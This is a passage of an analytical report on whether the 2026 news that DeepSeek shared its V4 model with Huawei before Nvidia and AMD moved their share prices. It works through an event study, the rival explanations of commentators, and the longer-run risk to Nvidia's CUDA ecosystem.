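The most useful argument for calm was in the Reuters story itself. Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, forecast a minimal effect because most companies did not run DeepSeek's models. People used them mainly for benchmarking, or comparing performance. Reuters also reported his view that new AI coding tools were shortening the software work. AMD's rapid improvement in the weeks after the launch fits that view, although its poor first day shows that a chipmaker can still look bad on a model that people use for comparisons.

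Bajarin's argument about customers is stronger outside China than inside it, where DeepSeek's models had spread quickly. It is also relevant to the fear about prices, which he was not discussing. If few Western businesses run DeepSeek's models, Western AI companies have less reason to match its prices. But businesses can still cite DeepSeek's low prices when negotiating with those companies, even if they don't use its models.

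Nvidia reported results that evening, with revenue of $68.1 billion, up 73% on the year before and above the $66.12 billion analysts had expected. Stocktwits, a social network for people who trade shares, covered the results and the early-access story together in an article republished as Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek Reportedly Withholds Latest AI Model From Nvidia And Other US Chipmakers* (2026). Asianet's copy is timestamped at the equivalent of 5.30 pm in New York, ninety minutes after the market closed. Stocktwits rated its users' mood about Nvidia "extremely bullish", with an extremely high number of messages. The users were reacting to unusually good results as well as to DeepSeek, so the rating doesn't show how they felt about V4, but it makes a panic among small investors that evening unlikely.

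The Stocktwits article also reported that a US Commerce Department official had told a congressional hearing on Tuesday that, to his understanding, Nvidia had not sold any H200 chips to Chinese customers. Many warnings left this out. Washington allowed limited H200 sales to China under conditions and still restricted the more advanced Blackwell chips. DeepSeek's choice of Huawei could therefore reduce Nvidia's future H200 sales in China, but Nvidia had few, if any, to lose at the time.

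Analysts at the large banks had already left China out of their reasoning. On 26 February Barchart (2026) reported that JPMorgan's analyst Sur remained positive about Nvidia even without data-centre sales in China. He expected demand from governments building their own AI systems, among others, to justify the share price. He also thought that cautious production would leave supply short of demand and lead to larger surprises in the second half of the year, and that investors were paying too much attention to short-term changes in Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products. Barchart added that Nvidia's shares had tended to rise in February and March, though that pattern is not evidence of their value.

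Nvidia's shares nevertheless opened lower that Thursday. In *Why Nvidia's stock is falling despite a historic earnings beat*, Nguyen linked the drop to the results. He suggested that investors had expected them because Nvidia's biggest customers had recently raised their spending plans, so the share price already reflected the good news.

The German finance site finanzen.net covered the subject again in early March, about a week after the Reuters story. Its article, which also ran on finanzen.at, was headlined *Nächste Hiobsbotschaft für KI-Aktien an der NASDAQ* ("Next terrible news for AI shares on the NASDAQ"), followed by "DeepSeek verbannt NVIDIA und AMD" ("DeepSeek banishes Nvidia and AMD"). A second headline, "Droht KI-Aktien der nächste Kursrutsch?" ("Do AI shares face the next slide in prices?"), raised a fall only as a possibility, though the word "next" recalls January 2025.

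Nvidia's Chinese business was also shrinking for other reasons. On 5 March, the news list beside finanzen.ch's *Better Artificial Intelligence Stock* (2026) included a Financial Times headline that Nvidia had stopped producing chips for the Chinese market. For shareholders worried about China, that decision was more informative than the order in which DeepSeek shared its model.

Later in March the discussion moved away from share prices. The Batch presented DeepSeek's decision as an escalation of the US-China rivalry. Blockchain.News' *DeepSeek-V4 Access Strategy* (2026), a digest of 25 March, relayed this view and suggested that the decision could change which suppliers businesses work with, how they evaluate models, and when engineers tune software and chips for each other. This is close to the fear about Nvidia's software. The share-price warnings had mostly left out that fear, even though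 it was the one most directly supported by Reuters' report of a head start in tuning.

### Which fear each commentator had in mind

| Commentator | Date in 2026 | Main subject | What it gave on share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomura, through Wallstreetcn | 10 February | Cost of AI and capital spending | Predicted no repeat of 2025 |
| Burry, through Wallstreetcn and Kotova | By 17 February | Capital spending on data centres | Predicted harm to data-centre investments |
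| CNBC, through Wilkins | About 23 February | Cheap competition for American AI | Predicted a possible fall |
| Catenaa | 23 February | Cheap competition for American AI | Reported that day's index falls, predicted a reaction to V4 |
| Bajarin, in Reuters | 25 February | Demand for Nvidia's and AMD's chips | Made no price forecast |
| Stocktwits, through Asianet Newsable | 25 February, New York time | Early access, Nvidia's results and exports | Reported a 53.5% gain over a year |
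| finanzen.net | Early March | Early access, under a headline about AI shares | Asked whether a slide was coming |

The finanzen.net headlines mix the fears most clearly. The phrase "AI shares on the NASDAQ" covers Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and none of them loses a sale because Huawei received V4 before Nvidia did. A repeat of January 2025 would require investors to believe that AI needs far fewer chips, or that American AI companies can no longer charge enough to pay for their chips. Evidence for either belief would come from V4's price and quality, not from DeepSeek's decision to leave out two chipmakers. In early March, nobody outside DeepSeek and its partners could measure that price or quality.

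Burry also combined two separate arguments, that V4 was a cheap rival to American AI and that Nvidia's chips were a poor choice because they use so much electricity. A cheap model could hurt Nvidia even if its chips were efficient, and inefficient chips would be a problem for Nvidia even without DeepSeek.

### Who earns money from the commentary

Many of these publishers can profit when their readers trade. Finanzen.net advertises its own broker, finanzen.net zero, at the top of its pages, and offers share trading for "0 Euro" plus the spread, the gap between the buying and selling price. BingX runs an exchange and earns fees when customers trade. Both can gain from headlines that prompt readers to buy or sell, such as warnings of a sudden fall. Banks such as Nomura and JPMorgan also earn money from clients who trade, and Barchart's report of a "Strong Buy" consensus on Nvidia came from the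 same industry.

The Motley Fool sells subscriptions to its share recommendations, so it has reason to keep readers interested in owning shares. Its article offered a choice between Nvidia and AMD but left out the option of buying neither. In mid-February, finanzen.at published the opening of the article with a link to the full text. On 5 March, finanzen.ch ran an article under the same English headline. At about the same time, finanzen.net warned readers of terrible news for both companies.

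## Did the news move Nvidia and AMD shares?

Nvidia's shares fell 5.5% on Thursday 26 February 2026, the day after Reuters reported that DeepSeek had given V4 to Huawei before Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia lost $259 billion of market value, the seventh-largest one-day loss by an American company, according to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia's Market Cap Posts Biggest Drop Since March 2025*. AMD's shares fell 3.4%. Readers of the Reuters story could easily have connected it with the falls.

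But Nvidia had also published quarterly results on Wednesday evening, so investors traded on both pieces of news in the same session. Most of the evidence suggests that the fall came from the results and from doubts about how long Nvidia's customers can keep spending. It's impossible to tell from share prices whether the DeepSeek news added a little to it.

### How an event study works

An event study calculates a share's abnormal return, the part of its move that the wider market does not explain. The simplest version, with one factor instead of Zhao's three, is the market model:

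abnormal return = share's return − (alpha + beta × market's return)

A share's beta is how much it usually moves, in percent, when the market moves 1%. A share with a beta of 2 usually loses 2% on a day when the market loses 1%. Alpha is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move. To estimate them, researchers plot the share's daily returns against the market's and fit a straight line. Beta is the slope of the line, and alpha is its height where the market's return is zero. The data usually cover 100 to 250 trading days and end before the event, so that the event can't distort the estimates.

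Researchers then compare the abnormal return with the share's normal daily noise, measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a day's abnormal return typically falls from the average. If abnormal returns followed a bell curve, about one ordinary day in twenty would fall more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average, and researchers usually call a result beyond that point statistically significant. The threshold is only a rough guide because share prices make large jumps more often than a bell curve implies.

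Researchers can also add up abnormal returns over several days, as Zhao did, but the noise grows with the square root of the number of days. It is twice as large over four days as over one, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

A significant result means only that something unusual happened. To attribute it to one piece of news, a researcher also has to rule out other important news about the company in the same window. Many event studies therefore exclude any company that reported earnings around the date, a rule that would have excluded Nvidia on 26 February.

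### The calculation for 26 February

The S&P 500 fell 37.27 points that Thursday to close at 6,908.86, according to CommBank's *Nvidia recoil drags Wall Street lower* (2026). That was a 0.54% drop from Wednesday's close of 6,946.13. Nvidia fell 5.5%, from $195.56 to $184.89, based on closing prices listed by Stock Alarm.

Beta is harder to estimate. Dow Jones' *S&P 500 Falls 0.87% This Month to 6878.88* (2026) and two earlier notes in the same series, *S&P 500 Falls 1.57% to 6832.76* and *S&P 500 Falls 0.10% This Week to 6932.30*, give or imply the index's close on nine dates between 20 January and 25 February. Nvidia's and the index's returns over the eight periods between those dates give a beta between 1.5 and 1.75, depending on how much weight the longer periods get. Because eight observations are very few, the table rounds beta up to 2, which attributes more of the fall to the market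 and makes an abnormal fall harder to find.

The table sets alpha to zero, which makes little difference over a single day. A share that beat the market by 25% a year would beat it by only about 0.1% a day.

For AMD, TensorWave Stock Dashboard's *Advanced Micro Devices Inc* (2026) gives both the closing prices and a beta of 2.02.

| | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Close on 25 February | $195.56 | $210.86 |
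| Close on 26 February | $184.89 | $203.68 |
| Return | −5.5% | −3.4% |
| Beta | 2 | 2.02 |
| Return expected from the market's −0.54% | −1.1% | −1.1% |
| Abnormal return | −4.4% | −2.3% |
| Standard deviation of earlier daily returns | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Abnormal return divided by standard deviation | −1.9 | −0.8 |

The market accounts for about a fifth of Nvidia's fall, and the abnormal part is roughly $208 billion. The choice of beta makes little difference, since a beta of 1 would give an abnormal return of −4.9% and a beta of 2.5 would give −4.1%.

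Nvidia's abnormal return of −4.4% is only borderline distinguishable from ordinary daily noise, despite the loss of $259 billion. The standard deviation in the table comes from Nvidia's 25 daily returns between 21 January and 25 February. Those returns include market-wide movements, so it somewhat overstates the noise in abnormal returns. On that measure, Nvidia's abnormal return was 1.9 standard deviations below zero, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. NYU Stern's *Nvidia Corp Asy. MEM Volatility Analysis* (2026), which uses a certificate representing Nvidia shares, forecast volatility of 41.85% a year for 19 February. Dividing by 15.9, the square root of the roughly 252 trading days in a year, gives 2.6% a day, which puts the abnormal return 1.7 standard deviations below zero.

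The result depends heavily on 6 February, when Nvidia gained 7.9%. Without that day, the standard deviation drops to 1.7% and the ratio becomes −2.5, well past the threshold. Nvidia's largest one-day fall in the 25 sessions before 26 February was 3.4%, a comparison that is easier to trust and also shows that Thursday's fall was unusual. But shares commonly move more than usual after a company reports results, so comparing Thursday with ordinary days can exaggerate how unusual the fall was.

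As in January 2025, Nvidia's own fall pulled the S&P 500 down. The Journal's *Nvidia's drop drags the US market down even as most stocks rise* attributes more than half of the index's decline to Nvidia. Briefing.com's *NVIDIA pullback weighs on market* (2026) reports that a version of the index that gives every company the same weight rose 0.6%. Whatever hurt Nvidia that day clearly did not hurt most other companies. Measured against the equal-weight version, with the same beta, Nvidia's abnormal return would be about −6.7%.

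### Two pieces of news in one session

Reuters dated its story 25 February. The summary on Asianet Newsable shows that the story was out by 5.30 pm in New York, but not whether it appeared before the market closed at 4 pm.

If the story appeared before Wednesday's close, Nvidia's shareholders reacted little that day. The shares rose 1.4%, and Fortune (2026) counted them among the strongest forces lifting the market. The S&P 500 gained 0.8%, so with a beta of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return was about −0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the story appeared after the close, investors could not react in a regular session until Thursday.

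Nvidia (2026) reported its results that evening and held a call with analysts at 5 pm. Revenue was $68.1 billion. The company forecast $78 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 2%, while analysts had expected less than $73 billion. The forecast assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China, so it already excluded any orders Nvidia might lose there because DeepSeek favoured Huawei.

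The abnormal return on 26 February is therefore the sum of at least three unknowns:

−4.4% = effect of the results + effect of the DeepSeek story + effect of everything else

Statistical methods can't split a single price change into three separate effects. The closing prices fit equally well if the results took 4.4% off the share price and the DeepSeek story had no effect, or if the results added 3% and the story took off 7.4%.

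The timing of Nvidia's fall is weak evidence that the Reuters story didn't cause it. Nvidia's shares rose as much as 3% in after-hours trading on Wednesday and then gave up the gain, according to The Motley Fool's *Is This the Reason Nvidia Lost 5% Today?* (2026). They opened on Thursday at $194.27, only 0.7% below Wednesday's close, although the story had been public for at least sixteen hours. Only about 12% of the day's loss happened before the opening bell, compared with almost three quarters in the DeepSeek shock of 27 January 2025. Trading was also lighter, at 361 million Nvidia shares compared with 819 million in the earlier fall.

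The gain disappeared overnight, while the Reuters story was spreading and the call with analysts was taking place. Investors could have been reacting to the DeepSeek news or to what they heard on the call. Most of the fall came on Thursday morning, when neither the results nor the story was new.

### What reporters and analysts blamed

Neither of Reuters' two market reports linked the fall in Nvidia's shares to its own exclusive about DeepSeek. The fuller report, *Nvidia shares fall as investors fret over returns, look past strong results* (Singh, 2026), described investors as wary of how Nvidia was using its money. On the earnings call, an analyst had asked whether shareholders would get back some of the $100 billion in cash that Nvidia was likely to generate in 2026. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, replied that the company wanted to keep investing in AI businesses around it.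 Nvidia had spent $3.8 billion on share buybacks in the quarter, about half as much as a year earlier.

Singh also listed competition, but mostly from American companies. Jacob Bourne of the research firm eMarketer mentioned Meta's purchases from AMD and the chips that large cloud companies were designing for themselves. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley said that investors who don't specialize in chips seemed worried, for about the fifth time in three years, that growth would slow. An earlier version of Singh, Ajmera and Masoni's report, *Nvidia shares fall as upbeat forecasts fail to excite investors*, quotes J.P. Morgan's analysts, who thought investors were unsure how fast Nvidia's data-centre business could grow in 2027 after its customers had already expanded their budgets so much.

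MarketWatch gave similar reasons for the fall. Nguyen reported Moore's view that the hyperscalers' spending was putting significant pressure on their free cash, the money left after investment. Rising memory prices were another concern, since Nvidia's chips need a lot of memory. Some analysts found the fall odd. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein wasn't sure what else investors wanted to hear.

Briefing.com, a market news service, attributed the fall to doubts about whether Nvidia's customers could sustain their capital spending. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia tops Wall Street's expectations again as data center revenue surges 75%* (2026) quotes Yvette Schmitter of the consultancy Fusion Collective, who questioned the smaller buybacks and thought a gross margin stuck at 75% might signal a plateau.

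None of these five accounts mentions DeepSeek. This is useful but not conclusive evidence that the news didn't drive the selling, because reporters write market stories within hours and choose explanations that sound plausible, and nobody surveys the people who sold. Still, the omission makes it unlikely that DeepSeek was a common topic among the analysts and investors the reporters called that morning.

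Michael Burry, who had presented V4 as a threat to American data centres earlier in the month, gave a warning on 26 February that was not about V4. Benzinga's *Nvidia Slumps Over 4%, Wall Street's Fear Gauge Rallies* (2026) reports that he compared Nvidia's purchase commitments, its promises to buy supplies in advance, with those of Cisco, which sold internet networking equipment, at the peak of the dot-com bubble. Such commitments become a burden if customers stop ordering.

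The most common explanation, that customers might eventually cut their spending, overlaps with what investors feared in January 2025. A cheap Chinese model could add to that fear even if nobody mentioned it. The fear didn't need to grow much. Nvidia traded at 24.5 times expected profit, according to Singh, down from 34.6 in late October. By the same simple valuation formula as for January 2025, a 5.5% fall from around 24.5 times profit requires investors to lower their estimate of long-run growth by a little under a quarter of a percentage point. Almost any of the worries above could have done that, as could several together, with DeepSeek as one small part.

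### AMD as a separate check

DeepSeek left out both companies, but AMD is a better test than Nvidia in one respect, because it did not publish results that week. AMD's abnormal return on 26 February was −2.3%, which is less than one standard deviation and not unusual for AMD. The stock had fallen by more than 3.4% on six of the 60 trading days up to 24 February.

The 3.1% standard deviation in the table excludes 4 February, when AMD fell 17.3% and led technology shares lower (Choe and Lichtenberg, 2026, *S&P rings up 5th loss in 6 days*). Including that day raises the standard deviation to 3.8%, which makes Thursday's fall look even more ordinary. One such day can heavily distort a measure of volatility. In Options Analysis Suite's *AMD Options History* (2026), AMD's 20-day annualized volatility fell from 89.7% on 4 March to 60.8% on 5 March, when the February plunge dropped out of the calculation.

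AMD's shares respond to news about Nvidia because both companies sell to the same customers. Comparing AMD with Broadcom helps to allow for this, because Broadcom also sells data-centre chips to some of those customers, but Reuters did not name it among the companies that DeepSeek had left out. On 26 February, AMD fell 3.4%, while Broadcom and the Philadelphia semiconductor index each fell 3.2%. If the difference of 0.2 percentage points measured the effect of the DeepSeek news, that effect would be very small. However, the moves of two chip shares often differ by much more than that for no particular reason, and AMD's new deal with Meta may have given its shares some support that Broadcom's lacked.

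Share prices earlier in the day fit a DeepSeek explanation even less well. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* showed Nvidia down 5.0%, Broadcom down 6.6% and Lam Research down 7.0%. Lam makes machines for chip factories and has no software to tune for V4. General fear about AI spending explains these losses better than fear about Huawei's head start.

AMD's trading volume also fell, from 44.6 million shares on Wednesday to 35.0 million on Thursday. Important news about a company usually leads people to trade its shares more.

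If the Reuters story appeared before the close on Wednesday 25 February, AMD's reaction should include that day, when it lost 1.4% while the S&P 500 gained 0.8%. The abnormal return is about −3.0% for Wednesday and about −5.3% for the two days together. AMD's normal noise over two days is 4.3% (3.1% times the square root of 2), so the combined fall is only 1.2 standard deviations. The fall also has a more obvious explanation than the DeepSeek news, which is that some buyers were probably taking profits. On Tuesday AMD had jumped 8.8% after announcing that Meta would deploy its GPUs in data centres drawing 6 gigawatts of power, a deal listed in Stoculator's *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. (AMD) NASDAQ*. Even after Thursday's fall, AMD was 3.6% above its price before the deal.

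AMD shares fell 15.4% in February, but the whole loss had happened by 4 February, three weeks before Reuters published its DeepSeek story. AMD closed at $200.19 that day and at $200.21 on 27 February. Readers who see the monthly figure in Yahoo Finance's *Why Advanced Micro Devices Stock Plummeted 15.4% Last Month* could wrongly assume that the DeepSeek news was partly to blame.

### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

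Even on a day without earnings results, an event study would have missed a fairly large DeepSeek effect. With a standard deviation of 2.3%, Nvidia's abnormal return has to reach about 4.5% to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Nvidia was worth about $4.75 trillion on 25 February, so a move of that size is about $215 billion. If the Reuters story had taken $100 billion off Nvidia's value, the loss would have been indistinguishable from noise. For AMD the threshold is about 6%.

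The data rule out a repeat of January 2025, when Nvidia lost 17%. To offset a DeepSeek effect of that size on 26 February, Nvidia's results would have had to add more than 10% to the share price, and they seem to have added at most the 3% gained after hours. If the results were worth that 3%, everything else, including DeepSeek, lowered the share price by about 7.4%, less than half of the earlier fall. Even that is a harsh estimate, since it assumes that nothing investors heard on the earnings call hurt the shares.

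The news may have had an effect of 1% or 2%, or none at all. The lower end of that range is more likely, because worry about early access to V4 should have hurt both companies, and AMD did no worse than the average chipmaker.

An event study also detects only surprises. Investors who already expected Chinese AI companies to favour Chinese chips would have lowered their estimates of Nvidia's and AMD's sales in China well before 25 February. They would have learned little from the Reuters story, because the news would already have been "priced in". The calm market reaction is therefore weak evidence of whether Huawei's head start mattered, and it would have been weak evidence even if prices had fallen.

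An earlier DeepSeek story is a useful comparison because it did not coincide with Nvidia's results. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), an American official alleged that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. The story came out before trading began on 24 February, and Nvidia rose 0.7% that day, even though the story could have led to tighter export controls, arguably a more direct threat to Nvidia than a few weeks without a copy of V4.

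### The two weeks after the story

Investors took a week to react to R1, so it is reasonable to look beyond 26 February. Nvidia's shares fell another 4.2% on Friday 27 February, while the S&P 500 fell 0.4%. Nvidia's abnormal return over the two days was −7.5%, about 2.3 times the usual standard deviation of 3.3%. That passes the usual threshold for statistical significance and strengthens the case that the fall was more than normal noise.

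Nvidia's shares did badly just after it reported results, but AMD, which DeepSeek had also left out, had an abnormal return of −3.1% over the same two days, well within its normal noise. These returns don't strengthen the case that DeepSeek was the cause. E*TRADE's *Home on the (trading) range* (2026) linked Friday's market decline to producer prices, which had risen faster than expected. Such figures make interest rate cuts less likely.

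The following days brought more news that could move chip shares.

| Date | Nvidia | AMD | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | +0.7% | +8.8% | AMD's deal with Meta; allegation about DeepSeek and Blackwell chips |
| 25 February | +1.4% | −1.4% | Nvidia's results, after the close |
| 26 February | −5.5% | −3.4% | First session after the results; Burry's warning about purchase commitments |
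| 27 February | −4.2% | −1.7% | Higher producer prices |
| 6 March | −3.0% | −3.5% | Proposed worldwide export controls on AI chips |
| 9 March | +2.7% | +5.3% | Rebound |

The proposed export controls were potentially much more serious for both companies than the order in which DeepSeek shared its model. Existing rules mainly restricted sales to China and a few other countries, while a worldwide rule could affect buyers anywhere outside the United States. The Motley Fool's *Nvidia and AMD Could Face Worldwide AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) appeared on the evening of 5 March, New York time, and both shares fell at least 3% the next day. Even that fall is hard to attribute with confidence, because E*TRADE had listed the American jobs report and the Middle East among the week's concerns, and both shares recovered most or all of the loss the following Monday.

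By Wednesday 11 March, two weeks after the Reuters story, Nvidia was 4.9% below its close on 25 February and AMD was 2.9% below. Normal fluctuation over ten trading days is about 7% for Nvidia and 10% for AMD, so neither fall would be unusual even without any news.

Energy was the only sector of the S&P 500 to gain in March, as oil prices rose, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026). Nvidia lost 1.6% that month, far less than the industrial sector's 8.5%, and AMD rose slightly. On 14 April, ten days before DeepSeek released V4, Nvidia closed at $196.51, above its price on the day the Reuters story appeared.

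## How much business could Nvidia and AMD lose to Huawei?

Nvidia and AMD had few sales to lose to Huawei in the short run. When Reuters reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had not given them early access to V4, Nvidia was already planning for no data-centre computing revenue from China, and AMD earned about 4% of its revenue from the accelerator it made for that market. The larger risk is that, over several years, enough developers could start preparing their models for Huawei's chips first, which would give customers less reason to pay Nvidia's prices in China and perhaps elsewhere.

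### Sales at risk in February 2026

Nvidia had already left data-centre computing in China out of its forecast, so Huawei could have won every such order there that spring without causing Nvidia to miss the forecast. The US and Chinese governments had both contributed to this exclusion. In 2025 Washington let Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, two inference chips with reduced performance, back into China. Beijing then blocked imports of the H20, according to Invezz's *Huawei Ascend 950 chip demand surges after DeepSeek V4 launch*.

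AMD still had Chinese sales to lose. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that ran the Reuters story, reported that sales of AMD's MI308 chip were $390 million in the company's most recent quarter. That was about 4% of AMD's total revenue of roughly $10 billion. At that rate, losing all MI308 sales to Huawei would cost AMD about $1.6 billion a year in revenue. Its likely loss from DeepSeek's decision was much smaller, because customers can use the MI308 for many models besides V4.

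Nvidia's forecast understates how much it depends on Chinese customers. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) explains that Chinese AI developers also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. Nvidia sells those chips to the data centres' owners, so a forecast that excludes China probably still includes these sales. Huawei could take some of this business if Chinese developers moved their work to data centres in China.

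### Was the effect "minimal"?

Ben Bajarin expected a minimal effect because most businesses did not run DeepSeek's models and AI coding tools had cut the work of tuning software for a chip "from months to weeks".

Reuters also reported that people had downloaded DeepSeek's models more than 75 million times since January 2025 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. This is weak evidence against the first reason, because downloads are a poor measure of business use. A company's servers may fetch the same model many times, and many individuals download a model only to try it.

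Bajarin's point about customers is weakest in China. Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 to their cloud customers on the day of its release, and Invezz, citing Reuters, reported that they and ByteDance were asking Huawei for more chips. His conclusion still holds there because Nvidia had so little Chinese revenue left.

AMD's quick recovery after V4's launch gives some support to the point about coding tools, and engineers have since got V4 running on much older AMD hardware. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the smaller model on four MI250 accelerators, which AMD launched in 2021. By September the system produced 89 tokens per second for one user and 1,327 per second in total for 64 simultaneous requests. These results show that AMD's customers could use V4 without an advance copy, but they don't show how much of the work AI tools did.

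If AI tools do make it much quicker to adapt software, Nvidia may suffer in the long run, because its customers could switch chips more easily and would depend less on CUDA. The tools would help AMD adapt its software to a new model, but also help Chinese engineers move programs from CUDA to CANN. This doesn't contradict Bajarin, who was talking about the immediate effect.

Bajarin also thought DeepSeek's decision was probably part of a wider Chinese government effort to disadvantage American hardware and models in China. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Huang warns DeepSeek running on Huawei chips would be ‘horrible’* gives this view some support. It reported that Chinese authorities had urged DeepSeek to train on domestic chips and that China was blocking imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect Huawei. DeepSeek also had a commercial reason, since it could not buy enough Nvidia chips. If Beijing was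 already steering Chinese companies towards Huawei, Nvidia would have lost most of those sales whatever DeepSeek did with V4.

### How CUDA protects Nvidia's prices

Nvidia gives CUDA away and makes its money on chips. CUDA supports the price of those chips because it makes leaving Nvidia expensive. A company that buys a cheaper chip also has to pay engineers to adapt its programs, and may run into new faults.

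*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, a July 2026 study, describes the difficulty of running V4-Flash, and a version of it that also accepts images, on 16 of Huawei's older Ascend 910 chips. The two systems together needed twelve changes to the source code of Huawei's inference plugin. The researcher turned off several features that speed up inference because they caused errors, and under heavy use low-level faults sometimes crashed the program. Huawei's software also had no compiler that could generate fast code for new operations while the program was running, so operations missing from its library ran more slowly.

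This was one machine with older chips, and the image version used combinations of features that the plugin's developers had not tested. A team with direct help from Huawei would have had an easier time. But most customers don't get the help DeepSeek gets, so they have to make the repairs themselves if they use Ascend chips.

If CUDA became less important, Nvidia might have to lower its prices well before it lost many orders. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%. If it had sold the same products for 5% less, its gross margin would have been 73.5% and its gross profit would have been $5.8 billion lower, a difference almost fifteen times what AMD earned from the MI308 in the quarter Reuters cited. A small price cut worldwide would therefore matter much more than the Chinese sales at risk in February.

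### Jensen Huang's warning

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave the best-known version of the long-run argument in April 2026, shortly before DeepSeek released V4. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek optimized its new models for Huawei's chips instead of American ones.

According to The Next Web, Huang feared that developers would optimize future models for Chinese technology. As those models spread to other countries, Chinese hardware and standards would spread with them, and he feared China would eventually overtake the United States. He did not think weaker chips would prevent this, because China has plenty of energy and many AI researchers. A country with cheap electricity can make up for slower chips by running more of them, and good engineers can get more performance from each one.

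Huang had a commercial interest in this argument, which implies that Washington should let Nvidia sell to China so that Chinese developers keep writing for CUDA. He was also talking about national power, so his warning is not a forecast of Nvidia's sales. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that he had stepped down as chief executive by November.

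The weakest part of Huang's argument is the assumption that companies using Chinese models will also buy Chinese chips. V4 is open-weight and ran on Nvidia's chips from the day of its release, so a company in Brazil or Indonesia can use it without buying anything from Huawei. Huawei also had too few chips to supply its customers in China. The argument would be much stronger if DeepSeek designed models that ran well only on Huawei's Ascend chips, but so far its engineers have worked to keep their models able to run on different chips.

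### TileLang and DeepSeek's work on two kinds of chip

According to The Next Web, DeepSeek spent months rewriting its code for Huawei's CANN and was moving away from Nvidia's CUDA. But the published code suggests DeepSeek wants to use both. Much of this work relies on TileLang, an open-source programming language for kernels. A programmer describes a calculation in TileLang, and a compiler turns it into instructions for a particular chip.

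Without a tool such as TileLang, V4's design would have required hundreds of small separate operations, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. DeepSeek's engineers used TileLang to replace most of them with combined kernels, both for training and for serving customers. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for TileLang and five other code libraries. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) lists the libraries, which include routines for multiplying matrices and passing data between chips.

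The same day, the German investment site wallstreetONLINE published *Nicht nur Chips* (2026), with a headline about DeepSeek and Huawei attacking Nvidia's "Herzstück", or core, and a summary describing TileLang as an alternative to CUDA. Developers who write in TileLang do depend less on CUDA, but TileLang also produces code for Nvidia's chips. It makes leaving Nvidia and coming back easier to the same degree, so it doesn't tie developers to Huawei the way CUDA ties them to Nvidia. Engineers also still have to tune the most demanding kernels for each chip.

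DeepSeek has even given up some accuracy so that its models can run on more kinds of chips. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its report on a later model, describes using a four-bit number format from an open industry standard for one part of the attention step. Other formats were more accurate in its tests, but DeepSeek wanted "to support as many hardware platforms as possible". Huang had warned of models optimized "in a very different way" from American technology, but this format does not tie the model to Chinese chips.

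DeepSeek has nevertheless moved production work to Huawei. In 2025 it served V3 and R1 on clusters of Nvidia's H800 chips, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). In December 2026 it published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives DeepSeek's own figures for customer traffic on the Ascend 950DT. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, and half received the first token of the answer within 277 milliseconds. The rest of the answer followed at about 138 tokens per second.

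DeepSeek also reported that each chip handled 929,600 tokens of input per second, but the system had already processed 97.2% of that input and reused the stored results, so each chip computed only about 26,000 tokens per second afresh. DeepSeek estimated revenue of about 118 yuan per chip per hour at its off-peak prices, or roughly 1 million yuan a year if the chip stayed that busy. The figures leave out costs and come from a small model with an unusually repetitive workload, but they do show that Huawei's chips can support a large commercial service.

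Nvidia may also lose useful advice from DeepSeek's engineers. Another Chinese article, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), retells a story from Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. Lee said that Huang once visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers technical questions, and that they suggested changes to Nvidia's chip design to relieve a bottleneck in moving data. A person close to DeepSeek told the site that working with Ascend and other Chinese chips was one of its priorities for 2026. Huawei can now use similar advice to design its next chips.

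Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. They think the two companies need each other, because DeepSeek can't buy enough computing power and Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to show that its chips work well. But DeepSeek is only one customer, and for CUDA to lose much of its value, many developers would have to make the same move, including some who are free to buy Nvidia's best chips.

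### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to Invezz. Mass production was to begin in April, with full-scale shipments in the second half of the year. TrendForce's *Decoding DeepSeek V4* (2026) also lists a plan for about 600,000 of the older 910C chips, twice as many as in 2025, and a target of 1.6 million for the whole Ascend line. Reuters' sources expected output to stay below demand because American export rules keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China.

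Huawei's 950PR is a good chip by Chinese standards but falls short of Nvidia's best. Invezz describes it as much faster than Nvidia's H20 but slower than the H200, and TrendForce cites Chinese research that places it between the H100 and the H200. The H200 was already well behind Nvidia's top chips.

The 950PR's slow memory is an important weakness that a single ranking doesn't show. TrendForce lists 112 gigabytes of memory that can deliver 1.4 terabytes of data per second. Nvidia lists 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200, more than three times as much. A chip can process many tokens of a long prompt at once, so its speed at reading prompts depends mostly on how fast it calculates. To write an answer, it has to fetch model parameters and earlier results from memory again for each new token, so slow memory holds it back. This makes the 950PR better suited to reading prompts than to writing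 long answers. DeepSeek's published figures for V4.1 Flash come from the 950DT instead.

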